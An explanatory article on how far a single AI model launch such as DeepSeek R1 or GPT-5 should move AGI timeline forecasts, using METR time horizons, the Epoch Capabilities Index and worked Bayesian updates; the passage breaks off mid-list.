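# How much a single AI model launch should change AGI timelines

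## AGI timelines, model launches and the two swings of 2025

An AGI timeline is a set of probabilities for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though forecasters define the threshold differently. Forecasters revise their timelines as evidence comes in, and few kinds of evidence get as much attention as a model launch. A launch is the public release of an AI model together with its name, price, default settings, demonstrations and publicity.

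In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States in AI. In August the American company OpenAI released GPT-5, and many concluded that AI had reached a plateau. Measured capability grew steadily through both episodes. How much one launch should change a forecast depends on what the launch is evidence of, and on some arithmetic. The answer matters because governments make decisions about chip exports, regulation and preparation for advanced AI based partly on when they expect it to arrive.

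### What a timeline contains

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. In mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters together gave a 25% chance of this by March 2028, a 50% chance by November 2030 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The 50% date is the median, and it is usually the only one that appears in headlines.

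A median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting AGI soon. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also splits the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. An official who heard only "2030" would plan for the next term, even though about two thirds of the probability falls outside it.

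The spread matters just as much when a forecast moves. Three readings of the Metaculus question cover the two launches and what followed. The earliest comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the October 2025 reading appeared beside a related question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
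|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

During 2025 the median moved later by a little over three years and the 75% date by seven. Then the median recovered most of that shift and the 75% date moved earlier by more than eight years, while the 25% date moved by barely half a year. A government worried about arrival before 2029 therefore had far less reason to change course over that winter than the change in the median implies. Some of the 2025 delay arose because nine months passed without AGI, so forecasters had to move the probability they had assigned to those months to later dates. The size of the swing also depends on which weeks one compares. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI, put the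 same median at July 2031 for the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later, a shift of under two and a half years.

Journalists have sometimes measured a change in timelines by comparing a most likely year with a median, which is a different kind of figure. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers did this with its forecasts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, the year they considered most likely. The newspapers compared that year with a later median and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but by less, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

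The dates also depend on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 to remove the condition gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which makes AGI by 2050 slightly less likely than not.

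Metaculus uses a different test with four conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises as a poor definition. It is hard to tell how much of the twenty-year gap between the Metaculus and expert medians comes from wording and how much from the people answering. Wording alone can shift a median by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

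### Frontier models, reasoning models and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The cost of matching a frontier model's performance falls quickly. In late 2024, OpenAI passed ARC-AGI-1, a difficult reasoning test, by spending about $4,500 on computing per question. 80,000 Hours reports that a year later, OpenAI got the same performance for $11 per question.

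A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. To make one, a company starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word, then has it attempt huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. When an attempt succeeds, training makes the model more likely to work in a similar way again. The finished model also uses much more computing time per question than older models, which answered almost immediately.

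Both ingredients raise scores, but forecasters care about the mix because extra computing time is hard to scale up repeatedly. In January 2026, the organisation 80,000 Hours attributed more than two thirds of the gain to computing time and expected slower progress as a result. Rob Wiblin, who presented that analysis, partly withdrew it six months later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a finding by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that the cost of a successful run stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge as models took on longer tasks.

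A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with about 90% for human experts. After that, the leading models' scores were so close that the test could hardly distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues describe two further problems: test questions leak into training data, and a high score may reflect skill at one test format more than the ability the test was meant to measure.

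Researchers therefore prefer measures that combine many tests or track something more concrete. The research group Epoch AI merges about 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### Three beliefs that ran together

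In 2025, public debate often treated three separate questions as one: when AGI will arrive, how fast AI is improving now, and which country leads. Evidence on one may bear only weakly on the others.

The speed of AI progress does not by itself determine when AGI will arrive. Wiblin says progress on Epoch's index has been two to three times faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, although other readings of the data show a smaller acceleration. He still thinks AGI may not come until the mid-2030s, mainly because models do far better on clean, checkable tasks than on messy ones. In one experiment, a company put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. If AGI requires competence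 at that sort of work, it could be far off even if models improve rapidly at programming. AGI could also arrive soon despite slow progress if little more is needed to reach it.

A country's position in the AI race is even less directly tied to AGI timelines. A country can close a gap because its own companies speed up, because its rival slows down, or because following is cheaper than leading, and each has different implications for when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues exclude comparisons between countries from their study of AGI forecasting. A close race may still push companies and governments to hurry, and a cheaper training method may spread to everyone. Someone who wants to shorten a timeline because China has caught up needs to argue for one of these effects and estimate its size.

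R1 was most directly evidence about the gap between countries, while GPT-5 was evidence about the pace of progress at one company. Many people disappointed by GPT-5 drew conclusions from it about the pace of the whole field, and then about the date of AGI, without checking how strong each inference was.

### What happened, and what people concluded

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, in December. Expectations of early AGI spread through the industry. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that it was three to five years away.

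In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model that still trailed the best American ones. Many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States in AI.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. As Wiblin notes, the model was on the existing capabilities trend, but the popular conclusion was that it had failed, that progress had more or less stopped, and that AGI was no longer a near-term concern.

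Forecasters who followed the field closely had reasons besides GPT-5 to lengthen their timelines that year. 80,000 Hours lists several, including that training on mathematics and code had not produced models that could reliably book a flight or organise an event, and that further large increases in computing time looked unaffordable. These reasons would have held even if OpenAI had released nothing in August, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the lengthening to GPT-5.

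**November 2025 to February 2026.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and programmers began handing it whole projects. On 5 February Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models within minutes of each other. The sense of urgency about AGI returned, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

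Progress did not plateau. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected slower progress. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving influenced them more than anything else, including any model launch.

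### Why governments need the size right

The success of American export controls on AI chips could depend on when transformative AI arrives. The controls keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the controls will have applied when they mattered. Ord points out that if it comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips, and the controls may have backfired. He writes that the White House considered this when it drafted the rules, but with shorter timelines in mind.

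Regulation and preparation also depend on when people expect AGI. Sarma and colleagues match an expectation of AGI by the early 2030s with urgent spending on safety, and an expectation of AGI in the 2050s or later with rules for narrow AI systems and care not to over-prepare. Much useful preparation, such as training specialists, founding an institution or building up a research field, takes years and does little good if AGI arrives first. An official who pushes the expected date back by a decade after one disappointing launch may therefore close a programme that nobody can restart quickly.

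Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should not be choosing a date at all. They compare AGI with military contingencies, which planners prepare for while still disputing the odds. They want agencies to plan for a range of futures and to decide in advance what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Under such a plan, a single launch would rarely change much. But money and staff are limited, and agencies have to divide them between early and late scenarios. That is hard to do without probabilities, so the size of an update still matters, though less than it would to a government that had bet on one year.

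### Judging a launch step by step

Before the launch, a forecaster writes down what the existing trend predicts for the new model, with a range, because almost any result can look like a triumph or a failure afterwards. Once the model is out, the forecaster measures it by the same method that produced the trend and compares the result with the prediction. The forecaster then calculates how far the difference should move the timeline, which depends on how much more probable the result is if AGI is near than if it is far off.

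The forecaster then discounts the publicity. A model's name, price, demonstrations and default settings all affect how it comes across, but most of them are weak evidence of what AI can do. Next, the forecaster checks for motive, since a wide range of credible dates makes it easy to settle on a convenient one. Finally, the forecaster reviews the record, because a series of dated forecasts can show whether someone keeps moving too far and then moving back, which is difficult to judge from a single change of mind.

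## Writing down what the trend predicts before a launch

A forecast made before a launch extends a series of earlier measurements, which must all be made in the same way. Many forecasters use METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, notes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The time horizon is also measured in hours of skilled human work, which are easier to grasp than a percentage on an exam.

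### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and the longest task takes about 30 hours. A program scores every attempt.

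To find out how long each task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The first study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The professionals had no background knowledge of each task, much like a new employee or a freelancer. On some of METR's own maintenance work, contractors without such knowledge took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code.

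Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At launch, GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

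An AI model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

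METR calculates a confidence interval by redrawing its data at random many times and refitting the curve each time. It redraws the families of similar tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. The interval is the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows roughly how much the estimate might have changed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. For GPT-5, the interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, or about a factor of two above or below the estimate.

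### Doubling times from March 2025 to November 2026

On a chart where each step up the vertical axis doubles the horizon, the record-setting models lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. They said the trend might have sped up in 2024.

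By August 2025, more evidence was available. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He judged progress on this measure to be perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the software that runs the tests. The new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models.

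| Doubling time for models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter with the new tasks, although the two columns cover mostly the same models. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks while the newest models scored higher, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

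The latest estimate is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 20 November 2026). They also found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

METR's estimates support a speed-up around 2024, but they do not settle whether there was another one afterwards, because METR changed the tasks in between. Read alone, the headline figures (seven months, then about four, then 3.6) suggest a steady acceleration, but METR's January estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, already shorter than the November figure. The estimates also do not show a return to the old pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that return for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable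 share of spending on computing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a second trend, based on different data. Epoch AI built it by combining scores from multiple benchmarks, although no model had been tested on all of them. A simple average would mean little, because old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near the maximum on old ones.

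*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, describes a way to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The method gives each model a number for capability, and each benchmark a number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores. If one model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch can use its scores to compare a 2023 model tested only on the old benchmark with a 2026 model tested only on the new one.

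The resulting scale has no natural unit. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), Epoch can merge many benchmarks because it does not tie the score to human working time, but this makes the score harder to interpret. The score is still convenient for forecasting because estimated capability has risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though the method does not use release dates. A forecaster can therefore add a fixed number of points per month.

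However, the trend line became steeper around April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the best scores have since risen nearly twice as fast. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on several measures and links it to reasoning models. The timing fits only loosely, since the reasoning model o1 came out five months after April 2024. Epoch also warns that the benchmarks with a long enough history are mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because answers are easy to check. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

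The trend may have changed again since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). If a trend can change that much within a year, a forecast for a launch many months away needs a wide range, extending further above the central estimate than below it.

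Using both measures also protects against being misled by a fluke on one of them. If a new model scores well above trend on METR's tasks but on trend on the ECI, the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks happened to suit it.

### A forecast for GPT-5

The formula for extending a time-horizon trend is short:

predicted horizon = baseline horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The obvious baseline for GPT-5 was o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, which METR had measured at 92 minutes. OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April 2025, 113 days before GPT-5. Two growth rates were plausible, the seven-month doubling (212 days) from the March 2025 paper and a four-month doubling (122 days), close to the pace of models released since 2024. In 113 days, the slower rate gives 0.53 of a doubling, or 133 minutes for GPT-5, and the faster rate gives 0.93 of a doubling, or 175 minutes.

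METR measured 137 minutes. At launch, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong listed that figure beside 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 had held the record since its release on 9 July, so a forecaster could reasonably have started from it instead.

| Baseline | Days before GPT-5 | Predicted at 212-day doubling | Predicted at 122-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
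| o3, 92 minutes | 113 | 133 minutes | 175 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Grok 4, 110 minutes | 29 | 121 minutes | 130 minutes | 137 minutes |

GPT-5 was almost exactly on the slow trend extended from o3 and well short of the fast one, but it beat both trends extended from Grok 4. The predictions from Grok 4 were lower because Grok 4 was itself a little disappointing. It scored 110 minutes, while extending the trend from o3 to its release date gives 121 minutes at the slow rate and 148 at the fast rate. Grok 4 launched only 29 days before GPT-5, so the choice of growth rate changes the prediction from Grok 4 by just nine minutes, and the prediction's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether Grok 4's own score was accurate.

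Using o3 as the baseline shows how far OpenAI had come in just under four months, and using Grok 4 shows whether the record had moved as expected. To judge the pace of the field, it is better to fit a line through all the record-setting models and read off its value on the launch date, because one lucky or unlucky score then has little effect. Someone who chooses the baseline after the launch can present the same 137-minute result as a disappointment or a success.

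GPT-5's confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes contains all four predictions. The fast and slow forecasts from o3 differ by 0.39 of a doubling, while the interval spans about two doublings. This comparison somewhat overstates how hard it is to tell the two forecasts apart, because o3 and GPT-5 attempted the same tasks, and an unusual choice of tasks would have shifted both scores in the same direction. Even so, one result could provide very little evidence about whether horizons were doubling every seven months or every four.

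The GPT-5 launch was real evidence against a sudden leap. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Reaching that from o3 would have taken 2.4 doublings in 113 days, or one every 47 days. Eight hours was far above the top of GPT-5's interval. We need a further calculation to work out how far this should move anyone's date for AGI.

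### When the measurements changed

Five months later, Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's score from 138 minutes to 214, an increase of 55%, or 0.63 of a doubling. (The 138 is METR's later figure under the original method, one minute above the figure from launch.) At launch, GPT-5's gain over o3 had been 0.57 of a doubling, so the change of method moved GPT-5's score more than the advance METR first measured between the two models.

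The score for o3 rose too, but only by 29%, from 94 to 121 minutes. On the new scale, the forecasts from o3 are 175 minutes at the slow rate and 230 at the fast rate, so GPT-5's measured 214 is now closer to the fast one. The doubling time implied by the two models fell from about 197 days at launch to about 137 after the revision. Someone who had concluded in August that progress was back to its old seven-month pace would have had to withdraw that conclusion in January, with no new model involved. Even the case against a sudden leap became weaker, because the top of GPT-5's new interval was 480 minutes, or eight hours.

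Most of these changes came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs, but the testing software also made some difference. When METR ran the original tasks on its new system, o3's score fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. A written forecast should therefore name the test version it refers to, and nobody should subtract a score under one version from a score under another.

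### What limits the yardstick

The choice of tasks matters most. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that this choice often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, which would also have been reasonable, the figure dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

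A model's estimated horizon also depends on how the curve is fitted. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20%.

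Long tasks are scarce, and METR does not know precisely how long they take. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five and used estimates for the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest tend to be overestimated, so the best models' measured horizons are probably too high. One attempted correction lowers them by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR labels measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

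Doublings also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so some of the rapid growth measured over that period may have come from this easier range. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5 were both already above 30 minutes.

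The slope of the trend is much more robust than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as people differ from one another. The difference makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. A launch adds only one score, which gives very little information about the slope.

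All of this concerns self-contained technical work with answers a program can check. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the length of the horizons varies widely between them. For its November 2026 update, METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. A forecaster who correctly predicts a model's time horizon may therefore still misjudge how useful the model will be.

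METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate some models at all. It added R1 to its list only on 6 March 2025, long after the public had formed an opinion of the model. A sensible forecast therefore includes a second measure, such as the ECI, in case METR never publishes a result.

### How well forecasts made in advance have done

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, suggests that writing a forecast down is worthwhile despite the noise. It asked 421 forecasters what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, including the best scores on five benchmarks. The median forecasts were close to the results on most of the benchmarks. The clear misses were Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and the revenue of AI companies. Revenue depends on customers and prices as well as capability, so there was less reason to expect people extending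 technical trends to forecast it well.

The survey covers a single year, and a median can be accurate even when most of the individual forecasts behind it are poor. One good year also does not guarantee another, and Todd later found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. But because the forecasters gave numbers, anyone could see where they went wrong, as they did on Cybench, and by how much. A prediction that 2025 would be "a big year for AI" could not have been checked this way.

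A surprising model can quickly make a good forecast seem too conservative, as happened to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR. She published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January, when METR's record time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of December. She raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. After METR corrected its fitting in March, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote on 5 March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, but that she did not take the 12 hours literally.

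By 20 November, the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The comparison with Cotra's January forecast is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and six weeks of the year remained. But 27 hours is well inside her range and close to her median, which had looked far too low after a single launch.

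## Calculating how far one result should move a forecast

METR measured 137 minutes for GPT-5. The slow trend, extended from o3, predicts 133 minutes and the fast trend predicts 175, so the result counts against the fast trend. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely each trend is to produce a score near 137, and Bayes' rule uses those probabilities to update the belief in each trend.

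### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. A 25% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 3, one part for and three parts against. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the result, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance and then sees a result that is twice as probable if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is 2, so the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a 40% chance. With a Bayes factor of 1.2, the chance rises only to 29%. Even an impressive result leaves the chance at 25% if it is equally probable either way, because its Bayes factor is 1.

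The denominator of the fraction is easy to forget. A mediocre launch fits the idea that AI has reached a plateau, but it is evidence for a plateau only if mediocre launches would be less common under steady progress than under a plateau.

A result that a forecaster expected should change their beliefs only a little. If they gave the result a 90% chance, seeing it can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A 40% belief can rise to about 44% at most and fall to about 33% at the lowest. The forecaster's current probability also has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the launch, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is 90% sure that a launch will raise their forecast by two points must therefore expect to lower it by 18 points if it doesn't, and should raise the forecast now if they don't expect such a drop.

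The limit applies only to learning that the result fell in the expected range. Where it fell within that range can also be informative, but using that information requires a full calculation.

### Three possible rates and one score

A hypothetical forecaster in August 2025 gives 30% probability to the time horizon doubling every four months, 50% to every seven months and 20% to every fourteen months, which would be a marked slowdown. These priors are only for illustration. GPT-5 arrives 3.7 months after o3 and raises the horizon from 92 minutes to 137, or 0.575 of a doubling.

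Each hypothesis predicts a gain of 3.7 months divided by its doubling time. The forecaster also needs to know how far a score can land from the prediction by chance. Assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, so that about two thirds of results fall within 0.6 of the prediction. The likelihood of a result, relative to a perfect hit, is then

exp(−miss² ÷ (2 × noise²))

where the miss is the gap between the predicted and observed gains, and the noise is 0.6.

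| Doubling time | Prior | Predicted gain | Miss | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30% | 0.925 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.253 | 27% |
| 7 months | 50% | 0.529 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.499 | 54% |
| 14 months | 20% | 0.264 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.175 | 19% |

The products add up to 0.926, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. No hypothesis's probability changes by more than four percentage points. The result almost exactly matched the seven-month rate's prediction, but the Bayes factor favoring that rate over the four-month rate is only 1.18, because a four-month trend would often produce a score this low too. Keeping 27% on the four-month rate turned out to be sensible, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later estimated the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

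The forecaster could have worked out before the launch that it would provide little evidence about these three rates. Even if GPT-5 had matched the fast prediction exactly, the Bayes factor for a doubling time of four months over seven would have been only 1.24, because the two predictions are just 0.4 of a doubling apart after 3.7 months, which is less than the noise. After a full year they are 1.3 doublings apart, and with the same noise a result that matched the fast prediction exactly would give a Bayes factor of about 10. Most of the information about the rate comes from waiting, so a forecaster who recalculates after every launch gains little over one who does so once a year.

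An eight-hour score, by contrast, would have raised the probability of the four-month rate from 30% to about 77%. But it would also have missed even that rate's prediction by nearly one and a half doublings, and a forecaster whose hypotheses all fit badly should suspect that the right one is not among them.

### Why the noise decides the answer

If the noise is 0.3 doublings instead of 0.6, the same score gives posteriors of 20%, 65% and 15%, and the fast rate loses ten percentage points instead of three. The formula divides the squared miss by the squared noise, so halving the noise raises every Bayes factor to the fourth power, and a factor of 1.18 becomes almost 2. Two forecasters who agree on the priors and on GPT-5's score can therefore disagree about how far it should move the forecast if one of them trusts the measurement more.

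METR's own error estimates support the larger figure. The 95% intervals run about a factor of two in each direction, so the standard deviation of one score is roughly half a doubling. A gain is the difference between two scores, so its noise would be about 0.7 doublings if their errors were independent. However, the two models attempt the same tasks and share some of the error. A note on the method's limitations, written by one of the original study's main authors, describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" (METR, January 2026). A figure of 0.6 fits that description. The noise would fall to 0.3 only if o3 and GPT-5 shared most of their error.

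METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the same author could not tell whether the true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. Those two values are 0.9 of a doubling apart, more than GPT-5's measured gain over o3. Running a model more times would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks, and METR has only about 80 task families.

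Even with a perfect test, some models would land above the trend and some below, because companies release models at different stages of their work and some training runs go better than others. Anyone estimating the trend has to count this scatter as noise, along with measurement error, which makes 0.3 even harder to defend.

The January 2026 revision shows what happens when a forecaster assumes too little noise. With the new tasks, METR scored o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, so the gain becomes 0.82 of a doubling. The last two rows below apply the new figure to the original priors.

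| | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| First measurement, noise 0.6 | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| First measurement, noise 0.3 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Revised measurement, noise 0.6 | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| Revised measurement, noise 0.3 | 45% | 49% | 6% |

The forecaster who assumed noise of 0.3 would have cut the probability of the four-month rate to 20% in August, then more than doubled it to 45% in January without any new model. The forecaster who assumed 0.6 would have moved from 27% to 34%. One revision can't establish the true noise level, particularly as most of the tasks stayed the same. But METR changed only part of the suite and the gain still shifted by 0.25 of a doubling, so noise far below 0.3 is implausible.

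### From the pace of progress to a date

So far we have calculated how fast time horizons are growing. A government wants to know when AGI will arrive, which depends partly on that pace. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is 6.2 doublings from GPT-5's 137 minutes. At the three growth rates, time horizons would reach that length in 2027, 2029 and 2032.

A model that completes month-long software tasks half the time is still not AGI, so the forecaster has to attach a chance of AGI to each rate. Say they give AGI by the end of 2030 a 60% chance if horizons double every four months, 30% if every seven, and 10% if every fourteen. Before the launch, the overall forecast is

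0.30 × 60% + 0.50 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% = 35%

Replacing the priors with the posteriors gives an AGI forecast of 34.4% with noise of 0.6, and 32.9% with noise of 0.3. A launch that moved the probability of one of the rates by three or four points has moved the AGI forecast by about half a point. The forecast moves less because AGI by 2030 is possible at every rate and certain at none, so part of each change in the rates' probabilities cancels out. Different chances of AGI at each rate would give a different answer, but the effect is limited. Even if AGI by 2030 were certain at the four-month rate and impossible at the other two, the forecast could only fall from 30% to 27%.

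METR's note gives several reasons for keeping this second link loose:

- Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.
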